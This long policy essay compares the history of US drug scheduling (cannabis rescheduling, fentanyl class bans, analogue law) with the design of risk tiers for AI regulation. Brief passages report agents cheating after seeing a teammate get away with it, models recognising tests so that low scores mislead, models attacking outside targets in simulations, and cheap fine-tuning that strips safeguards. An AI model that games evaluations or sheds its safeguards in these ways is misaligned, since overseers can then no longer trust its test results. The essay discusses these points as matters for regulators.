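Cannabis, which US law calls marijuana, is the longest test of whether officials correct a wrong classification. Congress put it in Schedule I in 1970 while waiting for more research. In April 2026, almost 54 years after the first petition for a change, the government moved part of the supply to Schedule III. The rest is still in Schedule I with heroin, although the American expert panel gave marijuana a harm score of 32 and heroin 82.

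### A provisional placement with no end date

In August 1970, while Congress was debating the CSA, Roger Egeberg, a senior health official, advised keeping marijuana in the strictest schedule at least until researchers finished the studies then under way. Congress took his advice and also created a commission to study the drug, led by Raymond Shafer, a former Republican governor of Pennsylvania. In March 1972 the Shafer Commission recommended that possessing a small amount for private use should no longer be a crime. President Nixon, who had appointed most of its members, rejected the recommendation.

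The commission's report had no legal effect on the schedule, because the Act did not tie marijuana's placement to the research Congress was waiting for. The Act requires the government to update and republish the schedules every year, but officials can republish them without reconsidering any drug's placement.

### Four petitions

Anyone can petition for a drug to be moved to a different schedule. A petition about marijuana was pending with the government for nearly 40 of the 44 years between 1972 and 2016.

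| Filed | Petitioner | Final denial | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | National Organization for the Reform of Marijuana Laws (NORML) | 1992 | 20 years |
| 1995 | Jon Gettman, a former head of NORML | 2001 | 6 years |
| 2002 | Coalition for Rescheduling Cannabis | 2011 | 9 years |
| 2011 | Governors of Rhode Island and Washington | 2016 | 5 years |

DEA's predecessor refused to accept the first petition to reclassify cannabis for filing, saying that the Single Convention, the 1961 UN drug treaty, did not allow the change. A federal appeals court sent the case back three times. According to DEA's 2026 summary, the court held in 1977 that the agency must ask health officials for an evaluation if more than one schedule would satisfy the treaty.

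The case eventually reached Francis Young, the judge who had recommended Schedule III for MDMA. In September 1988 he called marijuana "one of the safest therapeutically active substances known to man" and recommended moving it to Schedule II. He reasoned that a drug had an accepted medical use if a significant minority of doctors accepted it, and he found that enough cancer doctors accepted marijuana for treating nausea caused by chemotherapy. DEA's Administrator, John Lawn, rejected the recommendation in December 1989. He gave little weight to the experience of patients and individual doctors, and he applied eight criteria that DEA had written for MDMA.

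The appeals court objected to some of these criteria in 1991. The judges could not see how any Schedule I drug could be generally available or used by many doctors, as those criteria required. In 1992 DEA replaced the criteria with a five-part test and denied the petition again. The court upheld that decision in 1994.

### How the five-part test kept marijuana in Schedule I

A drug had to meet all five requirements to have an accepted medical use. Schedule I made most of them harder to meet.

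| Requirement | Obstacle for marijuana |
|---|---|
| Known and reproducible chemistry | Plants vary, and scientists could legally study only a few strains |
| Adequate safety studies | Every study needed a Schedule I registration and government marijuana |
| Adequate, well-controlled studies proving that it works | The same obstacles, and few companies willing to pay for large trials |
| Acceptance by qualified experts | Experts were waiting for the trials |
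| Widely available scientific evidence | Scientists had few trials to publish |

Until 2021, a single farm at the University of Mississippi grew all the marijuana that US scientists could legally study. Companies could use the farm's marijuana for research but could not sell it as a medicine. It was therefore nearly useless for the final trials before FDA approval, in which companies normally test the product they intend to sell. Few companies would have paid for such trials anyway, since anyone can grow the plant. DEA denied the petitions of 1995, 2002 and 2011 largely because no such trials had been done.

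A determined company could still get around these obstacles. GW Pharmaceuticals grew its own plants in Britain and showed that cannabidiol, a compound in the plants, reduced seizures in rare forms of epilepsy. FDA approved the medicine in 2018, and DEA moved it to Schedule V within months. FDA had also approved a synthetic version of THC, marijuana's main intoxicant, in 1985. The five-part test could therefore work for a purified drug sponsored by a company, but it worked badly for a plant without a sponsor, because the government restricted the research and then cited the lack of research as a reason to keep the restrictions.

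### From the HHS recommendation to the stalled hearing

President Biden asked for a new review in October 2022, and HHS recommended Schedule III on August 29, 2023. HHS used a new two-part test, under which a drug has an accepted medical use if licensed practitioners widely use it to treat patients under state-authorized programs and credible scientific evidence supports at least one of those uses.

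HHS found that marijuana passed the new test. According to DEA's *Government's Post-Hearing Brief* (2026), more than 30,000 practitioners were treating over six million patients with it in 43 US jurisdictions. HHS found scientific support for using it to treat chronic pain, loss of appetite caused by illness, and nausea from chemotherapy. The Justice Department's lawyers accepted the test in April 2024, and the Attorney General proposed moving marijuana to Schedule III on May 21.

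DEA chose 25 participants for a hearing due to begin on January 21, 2025, according to Moritz College of Law's *Federal Marijuana Reform Timeline* (2026). Two of them, both supporters of rescheduling, accused the agency of improper contacts with witnesses on the other side and asked the judge to remove it as the proposal's official defender. Judge John Mulrooney refused, but he allowed them to appeal to DEA's Administrator and put the hearing on hold in the meantime. In a letter quoted in The Marijuana Herald's *DEA Judge Urges Broader Participation in Marijuana Rescheduling Appeal Process* (2025), he stressed that nobody had yet heard evidence on the accusations.

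The hearing never took place. Mulrooney left in the summer of 2025, before the appeal was decided. The case passed to the DEA administrator, according to The Marijuana Herald's *Cannabis Rescheduling Case Transferred from Administrative Law Judge to DEA Administrator* (2025).

On December 18, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Attorney General to finish the process quickly. Four months later he complained that officials were "slow-walking" it, according to FDA Law Blog (2026). Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche signed an order the following week.

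### The treaty route

Blanche issued an order under the CSA's treaty clause before the rulemaking was finished. The clause lets the Attorney General choose the schedule he considers most appropriate for carrying out a treaty, in this case the Single Convention, without the usual findings or procedures. The order moved marijuana in FDA-approved products and marijuana covered by a state medical license to Schedule III. It took effect on April 28, 2026, the day it appeared in the Federal Register.

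In 2026 the government made a change quickly by citing the same treaty it had cited in 1972 to refuse one. DEA relied partly on a 1972 Justice Department opinion, which held that the clause applies to more than newly listed drugs. The agency had also used the clause to reschedule the cannabidiol medicine in 2018. The 1977 ruling required a health evaluation, and DEA answered that HHS had supplied one in 2023.

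The Single Convention requires a government agency to buy the whole cannabis crop, so the order has DEA buy each registered grower's harvest at a nominal price and sell it straight back for the same price plus a fee. Unlicensed marijuana stayed in Schedule I, partly so that the production quotas the treaty requires would still apply to it.

Opponents challenged the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within days. The campaign group Smart Approaches to Marijuana and a drug-testing association filed a *Petition for Review* (2026) asking the judges to set the order aside. The challengers' *Statement of Issues* (2026) argues that the treaty requires medical prescriptions, while state programs rely on looser "recommendations" or "certifications". It also argues that the government had no rational evidence that the marijuana sold under these programs is an effective treatment.

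Another challenger, the drug developer MMJ, has followed the usual route toward FDA approval and objects that the order helps competitors that have not. It does not oppose rescheduling itself, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *DC Circuit keeps marijuana Schedule III order intact amid legal challenge* (2026). The government replies that neither MMJ nor the drug-testing association has suffered the kind of injury needed to sue. The law firm Harris Sliwoski, in its commentary *Medical Marijuana Schedule III Litigation*, thinks the association will probably overcome that objection.

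On September 9 the court refused to suspend the order while it considers the case, ruling that the challengers had not met the "stringent requirements" for a suspension (Angell, 2026, *Federal Court Rejects Marijuana Opponents' Request To Block Trump's Rescheduling Move*). It did not rule on whether the order is lawful. In another brief, filed on November 24, the challengers called the order "audacious agency overreach" (Angell, 2026, *Marijuana Opponents Say Trump's 'Audacious' Rescheduling Move Is Illegal*). Marijuana businesses have also sued, but over restrictions that DEA attached to the change (Angell, *DEA Pushes Back Against Marijuana Businesses' Legal Challenges To New Rescheduling Rules*).

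The treaty route was fast, but the result may not last. If the challengers win, state-licensed medical marijuana could return to Schedule I. And if the government's reading of the clause is right, a later Attorney General could probably use it to move the drug back to a stricter schedule, again without the usual findings.

### A hearing without outside supporters

The April order did not decide how to schedule all other marijuana, which needed a new hearing. That hearing ran from June 29 to July 15, 2026, before Judge Derek Julius. DEA defended the move to Schedule III. The seven outside parties it admitted, including a group of three states and Tennessee's state police bureau, all opposed the move. NORML and other groups that supported it applied to take part but were turned away, according to NORML's *Judge Temporarily Stays Marijuana Rescheduling Proceedings* (2026).

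DEA's rules offer hearings to people whom a proposal would harm, which gives the agency a legal reason for its choice. That choice also protects the agency from a complaint that it shut out its critics. But DEA, which had resisted the change for half a century, was the only party defending it. Hasse (2026) observed in *Marijuana Rescheduling* that DEA's closing brief mentioned its own pharmacologist once, while the opponents' brief cited her 25 times. If the Administrator decides against the change, its supporters will have no evidence of their own in the record to use on appeal.

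Julius paused the case on September 29 because of the GAO report on missing procedures. In October he admitted the report as evidence but refused to hear more witnesses, since the record already held over 2,500 pages of testimony. Final briefs were due by November 5, after which the pause would end automatically (NORML, *Judge Denies Opponents' Request To Reopen Rescheduling Hearing*, 2026). In those briefs, DEA maintained that the report did not undermine its proposal, while opponents of rescheduling argued that the procedural gaps did (Angell, *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing*).

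Julius had not announced a recommendation by late November, and his recommendation will not bind DEA. The parties will have 20 days to object to it, and the Administrator will then decide, with no deadline (Cannabis Legalization News, 2026). Anyone who loses can challenge the decision in court.

### Is the two-part test sound?

The best argument for the new test is that Congress wrote "accepted" medical use into the statute, and the natural way to find out whether doctors accept a treatment is to look at what they do. In the MDMA case, a court had already rejected FDA approval as the sole measure of acceptance. The five-part test nearly restored it by demanding much the same evidence that FDA does. HHS also requires some scientific support, so popularity alone is not enough. DEA also notes in its brief that two of the opponents' own experts supported medical use in some cases.

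The opponents want Julius to apply the five-part test. DEA's lawyer told him that they could not use the hearing to attack the new standard, according to Law360's *Marijuana Rescheduling Critics Assail Government's Standard*. The opponents' case still has some force. Many state programs began with a popular vote rather than a finding by medical experts. Unlike a prescription, a doctor's certification usually does not specify a product or dose. Companies may also stop paying for trials if they can get a drug rescheduled without them, and MMJ makes a similar complaint.

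The new test is a better reading of "accepted", but passing it is weak evidence that a treatment works. This may be tolerable for drugs, because Schedule III keeps marijuana under federal control and a company still needs FDA approval to sell it as a medicine across the country.

The new test is also partly circular. A Schedule I drug can meet the first part only if states allow what federal law forbids. Marijuana qualified because about 40 states did so, and because Congress has barred the Justice Department since 2014 from spending money to interfere with their medical programs. LSD has no comparable programs, so it would fail however promising the research on it. The court objected in 1991 that a banned drug can hardly be in general use, and that objection also applies to this part of the new test.

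A test based on existing use would work much worse for AI than for drugs. A developer could earn a lower tier by getting its system into as many businesses as possible before the regulator reviewed it. Wide use is also poor evidence of control, because a system that behaves well in ordinary jobs may still fail in a rare and serious case.

### Rules for correcting AI tiers

An expiry date would have forced a decision on marijuana in the 1970s. The CSA already sets one for temporary orders, and it seems to get agencies to act. HHS's evaluation of the five designer benzodiazepines and DEA's proposal both came in the last six weeks before the temporary order was due to expire. Those drugs were easier cases than marijuana, so the deadline may not be the only reason the agencies acted.

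A law with expiry dates also has to cover what happens when the authority misses one. If the system then dropped out of the top tier, its developer would have a reason to stall the review, but if the placement continued indefinitely, the date would have no effect. Lawmakers could extend a strict placement once, for a short period, and then let the developer ask a court to order a decision within weeks. In milder tiers, where a mistake does less harm, the placement could lapse.

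Scheduled reviews would catch mistakes that nobody has a reason to appeal, including systems placed too low. Each review should require new findings based on current evidence, whereas the drug schedules are republished every year without them. The EU's AI Act relies more on the developer to seek a review, allowing it to ask the Commission to reassess a systemic-risk designation six months after it was made.

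The law should also state who has to prove what. Petitioners had to prove that marijuana had a medical use, but no official ever had to prove that it belonged in Schedule I, because Congress had put it there. For AI, a regulator might move a system to a stricter class on credible evidence of a serious failure, while a developer who wanted to move it to a less strict one would have to show that failures are rare. Unequal burdens are reasonable if releasing a dangerous system is a worse mistake than restricting a safe one, as long as both burdens are written down and possible to meet.

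For a simple measure, such as how often an agent breaks a rule, the burden of proof can be stated as a number. If an agent breaks a rule in 1% of runs, the chance of seeing no violation in 300 independent runs is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 300 clean runs would show with roughly 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean runs. A developer could complete these runs in days, whereas a drug trial takes years. But the result would mean little if the agent recognized the test or the scenarios missed the situations that matter.

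Finally, a tier's restrictions should not make it impossible to collect the evidence required to loosen them. The Future of Life Institute's Tier 4 comes close to doing this. Under Aguirre's version, developers could get the compute cap raised by proving that their systems were safe, but nobody could lawfully build a system above the cap to test it. The institute could fairly answer that a ban is meant to stop people from building such systems, and that proof should come from theory and smaller systems first. That position is defensible for systems that might escape control permanently, but the law should then state what evidence from smaller systems would be enough. Otherwise, the ban could outlast its reasons, as marijuana's did. For the lower tiers, an authority could license supervised tests so that developers can lawfully produce the evidence it requires.

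### Delay when models last for months

Marijuana has become much more potent over the past 30 years, but it is still the same plant, and a decision that comes decades late still affects millions of people. AI developers replace their models within months. The order of April 2026 came 32 months after HHS's recommendation. If an appeal against a model's tier took that long, the developer would probably have retired the model before winning. The decision would then be of little use to the developer, because the mistake would have lasted for the model's whole commercial life.

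Old classifications of individual models would therefore matter less and less, except for open-weight models, which stay in circulation. Mistakes in the criteria would matter more. Suppose a law bans training above 10²⁷ FLOP, and better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third of its previous level each year. After 32 months, developers could reach the ability the law was meant to prevent with about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a twentieth of the limit. A criterion that was too strict would do a different kind of harm by covering every new model as it appeared.

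A wrong placement can also affect later models if the regulator classifies new systems by comparing them with old ones, as the DEA does with drugs. If the regulator put the first agent of some kind in too low a tier, that agent's successors would tend to start there too, even after the original was retired. To prevent this, the regulator would have to test each new model and correct its records on any retired models it still used for comparison.

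## New variants, emergency orders and bans on whole classes

A regulator who has to test every new AI model needs a rule for when a model counts as new. Drug officials have the same problem, because a chemist can alter a listed drug slightly and sell the result as a different substance. The fifth premise behind AI tiers is that the categories keep up with new variants. Lawmakers have tried several ways to keep drug law current, and the broader ones control substances that nobody has studied.

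### Why a list of names invites small changes

A schedule that lists substances by name covers little else. If a chemist adds a fluorine atom to a listed drug, the new molecule may affect the brain in much the same way without being on any list. Officials then have to find it, identify it and gather evidence of harm, and by then the seller may have moved on to another variant. GAO's *Synthetic Opioids* (2021) reports that a federal researcher, a US attorney and members of Congress had all compared this effort to whack-a-mole.

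Detecting a new drug can take a long time. A laboratory needs a suitable method and a reference sample to identify a substance, and the laboratories interviewed for GAO's *Street Drug Analysis* (2026) consistently said they were short of staff and time. Police also do not always tell hospitals and medical examiners which new drugs are circulating.

The table lists four legal answers, from the narrowest to the broadest.

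| Legal answer | What it covers | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary scheduling (US, 1984) | Usually one or a few named substances | An imminent hazard to public safety |
| Analogue law (US, 1986) | Unlisted substances that resemble a Schedule I or II drug | Similarity, proved again in each trial |
| Class scheduling (US, fentanyl relatives since 2018) | Every substance that fits a chemical description | That the substance fits the description |
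| General ban (Britain, 2016) | Almost anything that people take for its effect on the mind | That the substance can have such an effect |

### Emergency orders and the kratom extracts

A temporary order lets DEA skip five of the eight statutory factors, including the drug's pharmacology and the risk of dependence. DEA also notes that it need not consider whether the drug has an accepted medical use, although Schedule I is defined by the lack of one. HHS can comment but does not have to evaluate the drug. Courts cannot review the order, but it lapses after two or three years.

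DEA used this power in 2026 against 7-hydroxymitragynine (7-OH), an opioid that occurs in traces in the leaves of kratom, a Southeast Asian tree. Manufacturers can make 7-OH from mitragynine, which is more plentiful in the leaf. Gas stations and smoke shops sell 7-OH as tablets, gummies and drinks. DEA had announced an emergency ban on both compounds in 2016 but withdrew it after many people objected.

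In July 2026 DEA announced that it would control 7-OH above a set concentration, along with three more potent relatives, but this time it did not include the kratom plant itself. It had found no sales of one of the relatives, MGM-16, but a vendor had listed it for future sale. DEA concluded that controlling only its close relative MGM-15 "would create a regulatory loophole", according to the Congressional Research Service. The order on the three relatives took effect on August 26.

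The DEA then revised its plan for 7-OH. In October, Diaz (2026) reported in *DEA Reevaluates Regulations on 7-OH and Other Kratom-Linked Opioids* that new notices would distinguish more clearly between natural kratom and concentrated products. The DEA filed the resulting order on December 4, and it is due to take effect on December 9. Perrone (2026) describes it in *Trump officials issue ban on synthetic kratom, spare plant favored by industry* as a ban on several kratom-derived chemicals but not on products made from the plant itself.

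The order uses two tests, as the news site EconoTimes (2026) explains. A solid product is in Schedule I if it contains either more than 1 milligram of 7-OH per gram or less than 100 times as much mitragynine as 7-OH. The ratio test makes the concentration limit harder to evade. A company could spread 25 milligrams of 7-OH through a 50-gram candy bar and stay at half the limit, but the bar would still be in Schedule I unless it contained at least 2,500 milligrams of mitragynine.

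This was slow for an emergency power. HHS recommended action on 7-OH products in July 2025, about 17 months before the order. DEA notified HHS about the three relatives in December 2025 and issued its order eight months later. Leading AI developers can release several models in that time.

### The "substantially similar" test

The Controlled Substances Analogue Enforcement Act of 1986 was meant to remove the need to find and list each variant first. Prosecutors can treat an unlisted substance as a Schedule I drug if its structure and effect are substantially similar to those of a Schedule I or II drug and the seller intends people to consume it.

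The law does not define "substantially similar", and chemists have no agreed measure of it. Two molecules can have similar structures and act differently in the body. In 1992 a federal judge in Colorado dismissed charges over a stimulant called AET. Chemists disagreed about whether it was similar enough to listed drugs, and the judge found that the law had therefore not given the defendants fair warning. In 2015 the Supreme Court reduced the problem by requiring prosecutors to prove either that the defendant knew the substance was controlled or that he knew the features that made it an analogue.

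Each jury has to judge the chemistry for itself, so a conviction in one court does not settle the substance's status in another. The Congressional Research Service's *Class-Wide Scheduling of Fentanyl-Related Substances (FRS)* (2025) reports that these cases take a lot of time and produce inconsistent results. The law is useful against a seller who is plainly exploiting a gap, but it does little to help a company work out beforehand whether a product is legal.

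### The fentanyl class

Fentanyl is a Schedule II painkiller, 50 to 100 times more potent than morphine. As traffickers began selling variants of it, DEA scheduled them one at a time and fell behind. On February 6, 2018, it issued a temporary order that put a whole class of "fentanyl-related substances" in Schedule I.

The order defines the class by structure. A fentanyl molecule has a central ring, a chain that ends in a second ring, a third ring on the other side, and a short group attached near the third ring. A substance belongs to the class if a chemist could derive it from fentanyl by one or more of five changes:

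- replacing the ring at the end of the chain
- attaching certain groups of atoms to the chain or its ring
- attaching certain groups to the central ring
- replacing the third ring
- replacing the short group with another of the same type

DEA can publish a list of members, but an unlisted substance is still illegal if it fits the description.

Because chemists can combine these changes, the class is very large. With just ten options for each of the five changes, 161,050 molecules (11⁵ − 1) would be possible. The Congressional Research Service refers to thousands. In the House debate of June 2025, the bill's sponsor, Morgan Griffith, said his committee had heard there might be 4,800, of which government scientists had studied about 30.

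DEA could not permanently schedule fentanyl-related substances as a class through rulemaking, because it would have needed evidence on abuse and medical use for substances that nobody had tested. Congress, which needs no such evidence, extended the temporary order ten times and then put the class in Schedule I permanently through the HALT Fentanyl Act in July 2025. The two-year limit on emergency orders is supposed to force a review, but extensions kept this one in force for more than five years beyond that limit.

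### Long sentences for untested substances

Opponents of the Act objected that people could go to prison for selling something harmless. A substance similar to fentanyl does not necessarily have a similar effect. For example, officials found that benzylfentanyl, a close relative, has no abuse potential, and the class definition excludes it. Nobody knows how many other substances without abuse potential the definition still covers.

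The penalties make this more serious, because an untested relative of fentanyl can bring the same sentence as fentanyl at a quarter of the weight. A first offense of trafficking 100 grams of a mixture containing a fentanyl-related substance carries at least ten years in prison, while the threshold for fentanyl itself is 400 grams. Frank Pallone, who led the opposition in the House, said that the bill covered users as well as dealers and that mandatory sentences ignore individual circumstances. He was right about the sentences but overstated the risk to users. The Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025) notes that a first conviction for simple possession carries no mandatory minimum.

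Supporters replied that officials could not wait for deaths before controlling each variant. Two milligrams of fentanyl can kill, and Bob Latta, one of the bill's leading backers, calculated that 100 grams of a fentanyl analogue could kill about 50,000 people. His figure assumes a pure drug as potent as fentanyl, but the law counts the weight of the whole mixture, including filler. Supporters also argued that controlling the whole class removes the incentive to invent variants. Griffith, citing GAO, said the flow of these substances into the country fell 90% in the year of the order.

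GAO found that police were encountering fewer fentanyl-related substances, but it did not determine why. China, a major source, imposed its own class controls in May 2019, which may explain part of the fall. Prosecutors have rarely used the class controls. Courts sentenced two people for trafficking these substances in fiscal 2019 and one in 2020, compared with 895 and 1,023 for fentanyl itself. Successful deterrence would produce small numbers, but they also suggest that few people have so far received the unjust sentences critics feared.

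The class-wide ban probably discouraged new variants of fentanyl, but it did not stop traffickers from selling fentanyl itself. Deaths involving synthetic opioids rose from about 50,000 in the 12 months ending July 2020 to about 75,000 in 2023. The ban also doesn't cover opioids with an unrelated structure, such as nitazenes, a family of very potent opioids that began to spread in the United States around 2019.

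Congress could easily have reduced the risk of injustice. Several rival bills included a quick way to remove a substance that turned out to be safe, and the SAFE Act would also have let courts resentence people convicted over it. The HALT Fentanyl Act has neither provision. DEA can remove a substance only through its ordinary rulemaking, which takes months or years.

Congress could also have defined the class partly by effect, as it did for synthetic cannabinoids in 2012. That ban covers substances that belong to certain chemical families and activate a particular brain receptor. It excludes related substances that don't activate the receptor, but someone has to test each substance to know whether the ban covers it.

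### Britain's general ban

Britain went further with the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016. Shops had been openly selling "legal highs", new drugs that the government had not yet listed. The Act bans making, importing or supplying any substance that can affect a person's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system, if the supplier knows or should know that people will take it for that effect. Suppliers face up to seven years in prison, but possession for personal use is an offense only in prisons.

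This definition is broad enough to cover coffee, so the Act exempts caffeine, alcohol, nicotine, food and medicines. Two prosecutions over nitrous oxide collapsed in 2017 because the gas is also a medicine. The Court of Appeal later ruled that the medicines exemption did not protect people selling it for a high. The Advisory Council had also warned that prosecutors would find it hard to prove that a new substance was psychoactive.

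The Act largely ended open sales. Hundreds of shops stopped selling the drugs, but street dealers took over some of the trade. A general ban works best against businesses that authorities can find and that have something to lose. An AI law of this kind would require approval for every capable system not on a list of exemptions, so legislators would have to foresee every useful product that should be exempt.

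### When an AI model becomes a new system

An AI system is often easier to alter than a molecule. A developer or customer can do it in at least four ways, and training compute is a poor indicator of any of them.

| Change | What happens | What a compute count misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Someone trains an existing model further, often on a small set of examples | A little extra training can remove safeguards |
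| Tools | Someone connects the model to a browser, a command line or company accounts | The model can do more with no new training |
| Teams | Someone runs many agents together on one task | Each model may fall below the threshold |
| Distillation | Someone trains a new model on a stronger model's outputs | The new model may need far less compute than the one it learned from |

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, describes a harder case. A company uses a regulated model to invent a better design, then trains a second model with that design, using too little compute to trigger the law. The second model shares no parameters with the first and may never have been trained on its outputs. Whether it counts as a derivative depends on how much of the invention came from the first model rather than people.

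Combinations can also be riskier than their parts. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology and a weak model that has it. A regulator who tested the two separately could miss the danger of using them together. Agents' behavior can change in a group as well. In Vaid's experiments, agents that seldom cheated alone did so after seeing a teammate get away with it.

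A workable rule would list the changes that reopen a classification, such as retraining that weakens safeguards or access to a new kind of sensitive system, and monitor the rest. Customers connect models to new tools all the time, so reviewing every change would be impractical. But if no change triggered a review, a developer could get approval for a restrained version and then sell a much more powerful one.

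### How a compute threshold ages

A numerical threshold needs no list of names, but its meaning changes as technology improves. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a job that cost $1 million would cost about $5,900 two years later.

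The price of some tasks has fallen much faster than 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold fall. At 13-fold a year, the price would have fallen about 47-fold.

These figures measure the cost of using a model, not the compute needed to train it. Cheaper chips and lower prices reduce the cost of an answer without changing the number of calculations in a training run, so the estimate doesn't show how quickly a training threshold becomes outdated. If training compute fell as fast, a system that needs 10²⁷ FLOP today, the Future of Life Institute's limit, would need about 6 × 10²⁴ in two years, below even the EU's threshold. If it fell threefold a year, the system would still need about 10²⁶.

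The estimate is more relevant to the institute's cap on how fast a system runs. To the extent that costs fall because models need fewer calculations per answer, the same cap allows more work each year.

Ball and Ramakrishnan describe how quickly a training-compute threshold can miss capable models. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. At about the same time, OpenAI released o1, which improved its answers by using more computation on each question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many leading models in coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the threshold.

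Even counting training compute is contentious. Legislators would have to decide whether to include failed training runs and the compute used to generate artificial training data. If models keep learning after release, the total might keep rising indefinitely.

A threshold can also become too broad as computing gets cheaper and ordinary models exceed it. Regulators would then spend their time on systems that are no longer unusual. Officials can update the threshold, but no single threshold can include small, efficient models and exclude large, harmless ones.

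### A "substantially similar" rule for derivative models

One remedy is to presume that any model derived from a top-tier model belongs in the same tier. This would be easier to apply than the analogue law in one respect. A chemist can't tell from a molecule whether its maker started from fentanyl, but developers keep training records, and a fine-tuned model shares most of its parameters with the original. Legislators could therefore define similarity by whether one model was derived from another, and avoid arguments about how alike the two are.

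The EU already has a rule of this kind for modified models. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model generally takes on the provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. This threshold spares small businesses that make minor adjustments. However, removing a model's safeguards usually takes far less compute, so the compute used is a poor measure of how dangerous a modification is.

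Distillation is harder to police, because the new model has its own parameters and its developer may conceal where the training data came from. A rule based on descent would also cover too much. A small spelling corrector could fall in the top tier because it learned from a top-tier model, much as an inactive chemical can fall in the fentanyl class.

The HALT Fentanyl Act's omissions suggest two safeguards. A developer should be able to move a derivative to a lower tier quickly by showing that it lacks the dangerous abilities. Someone who uses a derivative without knowing its origin should not face the same penalty as the person who concealed that origin.

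### Capability triggers

A law could instead define its tiers by what a system can do, regardless of its origin or size. A 2019 bill took this approach to drugs and would have placed in Schedule I every substance that activates the main opioid receptor. Such a definition would cover nitazenes as well as fentanyl's relatives, but also morphine unless Congress made an exception.

A capability trigger for AI would treat a distilled model and its teacher alike if they could do the same things. It could also apply to a team of agents if evaluators tested the team. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that legislators can write such triggers yet. Dangerous properties may emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure, and experts disagree about which ones matter. A developer would also have a reason not to look for a property that would bring its model under the law.

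The doubts about measurement have weakened since 2025. UK AISI's simulations, for example, found large differences in how often models attacked outside targets. Such attacks are close to the clearly dangerous behavior that Ball and Ramakrishnan thought might one day serve as a trigger. But a low score is hard to interpret when models can recognize tests, and developers still have an incentive not to test. Legislators could counter that incentive by requiring tests at set points in training and giving independent evaluators access to the model, so that a developer gained nothing by avoiding its own tests.

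### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base the law's coverage on the company developing the AI. Their sample wording covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development for advanced general-purpose AI. They think this would cover the companies at the frontier, which they estimate number five to ten in the United States, but not startups.

The largest companies change much more slowly than their models, so officials would rarely need to revise the definition of a covered company. A company could not escape its duties by renaming a model or splitting it into smaller ones. The law could also address risks that no test of a single model would reveal, such as poor protection of trade secrets or an employee who sabotages the company's safety systems.

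Ball and Ramakrishnan contrast AI with medicines, which the law regulates product by product. A manufacturer usually cannot make a pill more dangerous after it leaves the factory. An AI developer can change a model that millions of people already use, and a security failure at the developer can affect all of its products at once. Banks are a closer comparison, because bad management can quickly turn a safe financial product into a risky one. Drug scheduling also regulates companies to some extent, since manufacturers must register with the DEA, but a drug's schedule still determines which rules apply.

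However, the approach has a serious gap, because models spread beyond the companies that can afford to develop them. If a covered company releases open weights, a small firm could spend $2 million retraining the model to ignore its limits and still be far below the $1 billion trigger, even if its version were more dangerous than anything the large company sells. Falling costs would widen the gap, because more small firms could afford to run such a model at scale.

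Regulating developers is probably the best of the three remedies for keeping up with new models at the largest companies, including models they use only in-house. It works less well once a model is public. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who do not propose it as the only form of regulation, suggest that a model's properties could trigger duties for the whole company. Under such a law, the small firm could be covered if its retrained model crossed a capability threshold. An authority would still have to find the firm, and anyone who had already downloaded the retrained model could keep running it.

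## Restricting access to the most dangerous tier

A regulator can classify a model correctly and still be unable to stop people from running it. The sixth premise behind AI tiers is that restricting the top tier does more good than harm. Whether that is true depends on the controls attached to the tier. More than fifty years of restrictions on Schedule I and II drugs have kept some drugs scarce, but they have also slowed research and prolonged shortages of medicines. They did not prevent the opioid crisis, which began with a correctly scheduled drug.

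### Who may handle Schedule I and II drugs

The House committee that reported on the CSA in 1970 wanted controlled drugs to move only through "legitimate channels". Registration, vaults, written orders and production quotas all serve that aim. Lawrence and Pozen point out that the checks are much stricter at the start of the channel than at the end. Bulk manufacturers face demanding requirements, whereas registration is almost a formality for doctors. Until 1984 the Justice Department could not refuse to register a doctor who had a state license, and it still very rarely refuses one.

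Scientists face more scrutiny than doctors, although they handle far smaller amounts of drugs. Anyone who wants to study a Schedule I drug must register for that purpose, even if they are already registered for Schedule II. The applicant sends DEA a protocol describing the study, the quantity of the drug and where the laboratory will store it. HHS then judges the applicant's qualifications and the merit of the protocol, while DEA checks the safeguards against theft, often by inspecting the laboratory. A scientist who later needs more of the drug, or wants to go beyond the approved protocol, must seek approval again. Many states also require their own license.

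These rules contributed to decades of lost research on marijuana and psychedelics. Congress relaxed them in the HALT Fentanyl Act of July 2025. A scientist who already holds a Schedule I or II research registration can now begin a new Schedule I study 30 days after notifying DEA. If the scientist has no registration, DEA has 45 days to grant one or start proceedings to refuse it. Colleagues at the same institution can share a registration. The faster route is open only to studies that certain federal departments fund or conduct, or that FDA has allowed to proceed as drug trials, so it does little for privately funded laboratories doing early-stage research.

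An AI law could include from the start a lawful way for outside evaluators to study top-tier models. Evaluators such as METR found weaknesses in developers' safety claims that the developers had not publicized. If only a licensed developer could lawfully work with a top-tier model, the public would depend on that developer's account of it.

### Quotas and drug shortages

The DEA divides the national production cap among the companies that make the raw drug, and it also limits how much each maker of tablets or injections can buy. Even research drugs have caps. The 2026 cap for MDMA was 12,000 grams, according to PolicyRisk's *DEA Caps Ephedrine Quotas* (2026).

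Under this arrangement, if a factory closes, its competitors cannot simply make more, because each has its own quota. Brookings' *Bound by quota* (2026) argues that the system has become so elaborate and rigid that even modest disruptions are more likely to cause shortages, and that those shortages last longer. Brookings notes that when the report appeared in February, the FDA listed morphine, fentanyl, hydromorphone and key stimulants for attention deficit disorder as in short supply. Quotas were not the only cause, since economic pressures affect the supply of all prescription drugs.

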